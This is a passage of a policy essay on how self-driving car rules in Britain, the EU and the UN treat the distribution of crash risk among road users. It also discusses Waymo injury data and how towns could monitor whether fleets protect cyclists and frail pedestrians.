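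In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself on public roads. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the final version should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the safety standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than the average driver's. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under principle 7, they should be considerate around people who are more at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people.

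The department had asked for evidence the year before. In its summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. But none of the 65 organisations that responded was listed as a disability group, so disabled people, who perhaps have the most to lose, had little part in that majority.

A draft global regulation would also require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported in June. According to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, the draft becomes UN Regulation No. 185 unless enough member countries object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains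 that a parallel UN technical regulation relies on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single performance figure. A manufacturer could use its safety case to show how it distributes risk between road users, as well as the total risk.

These standards differ in how they would treat policy A, which makes the town safer on average than human drivers do but raises the cyclists' rate from 18 to 20.

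| Standard | Status | Would A pass? |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of unreasonable risk: a higher *overall* risk than with a human driver | In force | Yes |
| Expert group's minimum: no increase in harm to users or to other road users | Advice | No, if it applies to cyclists separately |
| Draft British principle 6: no disproportionate increase for any group | Draft | Depends on whether 11% is disproportionate |

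The wording of the expert group's minimum comes from Reed (2021). The British paper could also be clearer. The Department for Transport writes in its explanation that better road safety shouldn't come at the expense of any group, which would exclude A, but the draft principle excludes only disproportionate increases in risk. B, C and D make all three groups safer than human drivers do, so they pass every test in the table. The law would leave the choice between them to the people behind the veil, or to the manufacturer.

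### Is extra care for frail people forbidden?

A car that slows down for an 80-year-old because she looks frail is responding to a personal characteristic. This could count as the weighting that the EU regulation forbids or as the protection it calls for, probably depending on who else is in danger.

If protecting her only delays the car by a few seconds, it doesn't put anyone else's life at risk, so the ban doesn't apply. The draft British principles encourage such care. The expert group's fifth recommendation also supports it, though its examples are kinds of road user rather than frail individuals.

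It is less obvious whether the car may move towards the centre line to give her more room, since this slightly endangers an oncoming driver. The more natural reading of the regulation is that it may, because the ban on weighing one life against another is in the part on emergencies. The part on ordinary driving requires the car to keep appropriate distances and adapt to safety risks. A strict reader could still argue that the car is always weighing lives, because every position in the lane puts somebody's life at some risk.

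In an emergency, the car might have to hit either an 80-year-old or a 30-year-old. A planner that used age to estimate harm would steer towards the 30-year-old, who is less likely to be seriously injured. She would be hit because of her age, which is hard to distinguish from weighting by a personal characteristic, even though the designer could say the planner was predicting injuries and not ranking lives. The German rule explicitly names age and physical constitution among such characteristics.

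Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, a legal commentary, treats equal respect for every life as compatible with special protection for vulnerable road users. Its examples are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who are vulnerable because they have no car body around them. A planner can allow for that in an emergency without knowing anything about the individual. Absolute priority for child pedestrians in a crash, one of the possible rules that Evans and colleagues mention, would be much harder to reconcile with the ban, because it depends on age.

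The formula with *w* doesn't avoid the problem, even though it doesn't include age. It gives extra weight to whoever has the highest risk, and the planner can't calculate that a frail pedestrian has the highest risk without using her frailty.

The expert group's sixth recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the EU rule. If a car allows for individual frailty in ordinary driving but must ignore it in an emergency, its crash behaviour no longer follows from how it distributes risk the rest of the time. Engineers have to define when one set of rules replaces the other, and a learned system may have no obvious place for that switch. The best way to reduce the conflict is to protect frail people early, through lower speeds and wider gaps, so that fewer emergencies happen. In the emergencies that remain, the car can base its decisions on speed, direction, mass and whether a person is inside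 a vehicle.

### Injury records from cars already on the road

The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. The research covers 56.7 million miles travelled without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since then.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% |
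| Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% |
| Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury to anyone | 85% |

The researchers compared Waymo's crashes per mile with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, based largely on police records. Such comparisons are difficult because police never hear about some minor crashes, and robotaxis may drive on different streets and at different times from other cars. The human figure also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a car is as safe as the careful and competent driver in the British standard. The department warns that one company's results may not apply to others or to British roads.

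The department gives no separate figure for people in cars, which is the biggest gap for judging how risk is distributed. We therefore can't tell whether pedestrians and cyclists gained more or less than occupants. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, but that figure also combines people inside and outside vehicles. The pedestrian figures don't separate children or frail adults from other pedestrians.

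Percentages can also make the remaining risks look more equal than they are. A 92% reduction leaves 8% of the original risk, while an 82% reduction leaves 18%. If the town's rates with human drivers, 14 for pedestrians and 18 for cyclists, fell by these percentages, they would drop to about 1.1 and 3.2. Both groups would be far safer, but a cyclist's risk would go from 1.3 to 2.9 times a pedestrian's. Someone who follows maximin would welcome this result, but someone who cares about the ratio between the two groups would not. The difference between 92% and 82% may be partly due to chance, because injuries to cyclists are rare even over tens of millions of miles.

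### Checking whether people got the distribution they chose

Before the cars arrive, the town should publish the injury rate it expects for each position. It can later compare these predictions with the records, provided the records list injuries by type of road user and somebody measures how much each group travels. Several respondents to the Department for Transport's call for evidence asked for incident data in this form.

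The comparison takes a long time in a small town. The next table assumes a town of 100,000 people where every car follows the same policy. The last column is the time needed for an 80% chance of noticing that the cars are behaving as they would under A instead of the policy people chose.

| Group | Injuries a year under A | Under the chosen policy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists (20,000 people) | 4 | 2 (policy B) | about 6 years |
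| Frail pedestrians (2,000 people) | 0.56 | 0.28 (policy D) | about 41 years |

In a city of a million people, injury records would take about seven months to reveal a failure to protect cyclists and four years to reveal a failure to protect frail pedestrians. If self-driving cars did only 5% of the driving there, it would take about twenty times as long, or 11 years and 80 years. So injury records will be slowest to reveal a failure to protect the smallest groups, even when people chose the policy to protect them. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical safety target partly because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results.

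Driving behaviour provides evidence much sooner than crash records do. A fleet passes thousands of cyclists a day, so within weeks the town could check how much room the cars leave them, how fast the cars go near pedestrians and how often they brake hard. It could make the same checks for people with canes or wheelchairs. These measurements are useful only if they predict injuries, so the town would still need crash records to eventually confirm that they do.

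The EU regulation requires a car to log an intentional lane crossing, such as one made to give a cyclist more room, only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds. The log therefore includes some of the passes that went wrong but not those that went well, so it can't be used to calculate how often passes go wrong. The required entries also don't include how much room the car left or what kind of road user it was passing. A town that wants these records would have to ask for them when it lets the fleet in.

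The two kinds of record are most useful together. Suppose the town chose B and expected 10 serious injuries a year per 100,000 cyclists, but the rate turns out to be 14. If the cars have been leaving less room than planned, the developer has to correct the software. If they have been leaving the planned amount, the risk estimates were probably wrong, and participants chose B based on bad numbers. Or people may be cycling more because they feel safer, which could raise the yearly rate even though each hour of cycling has become less dangerous.
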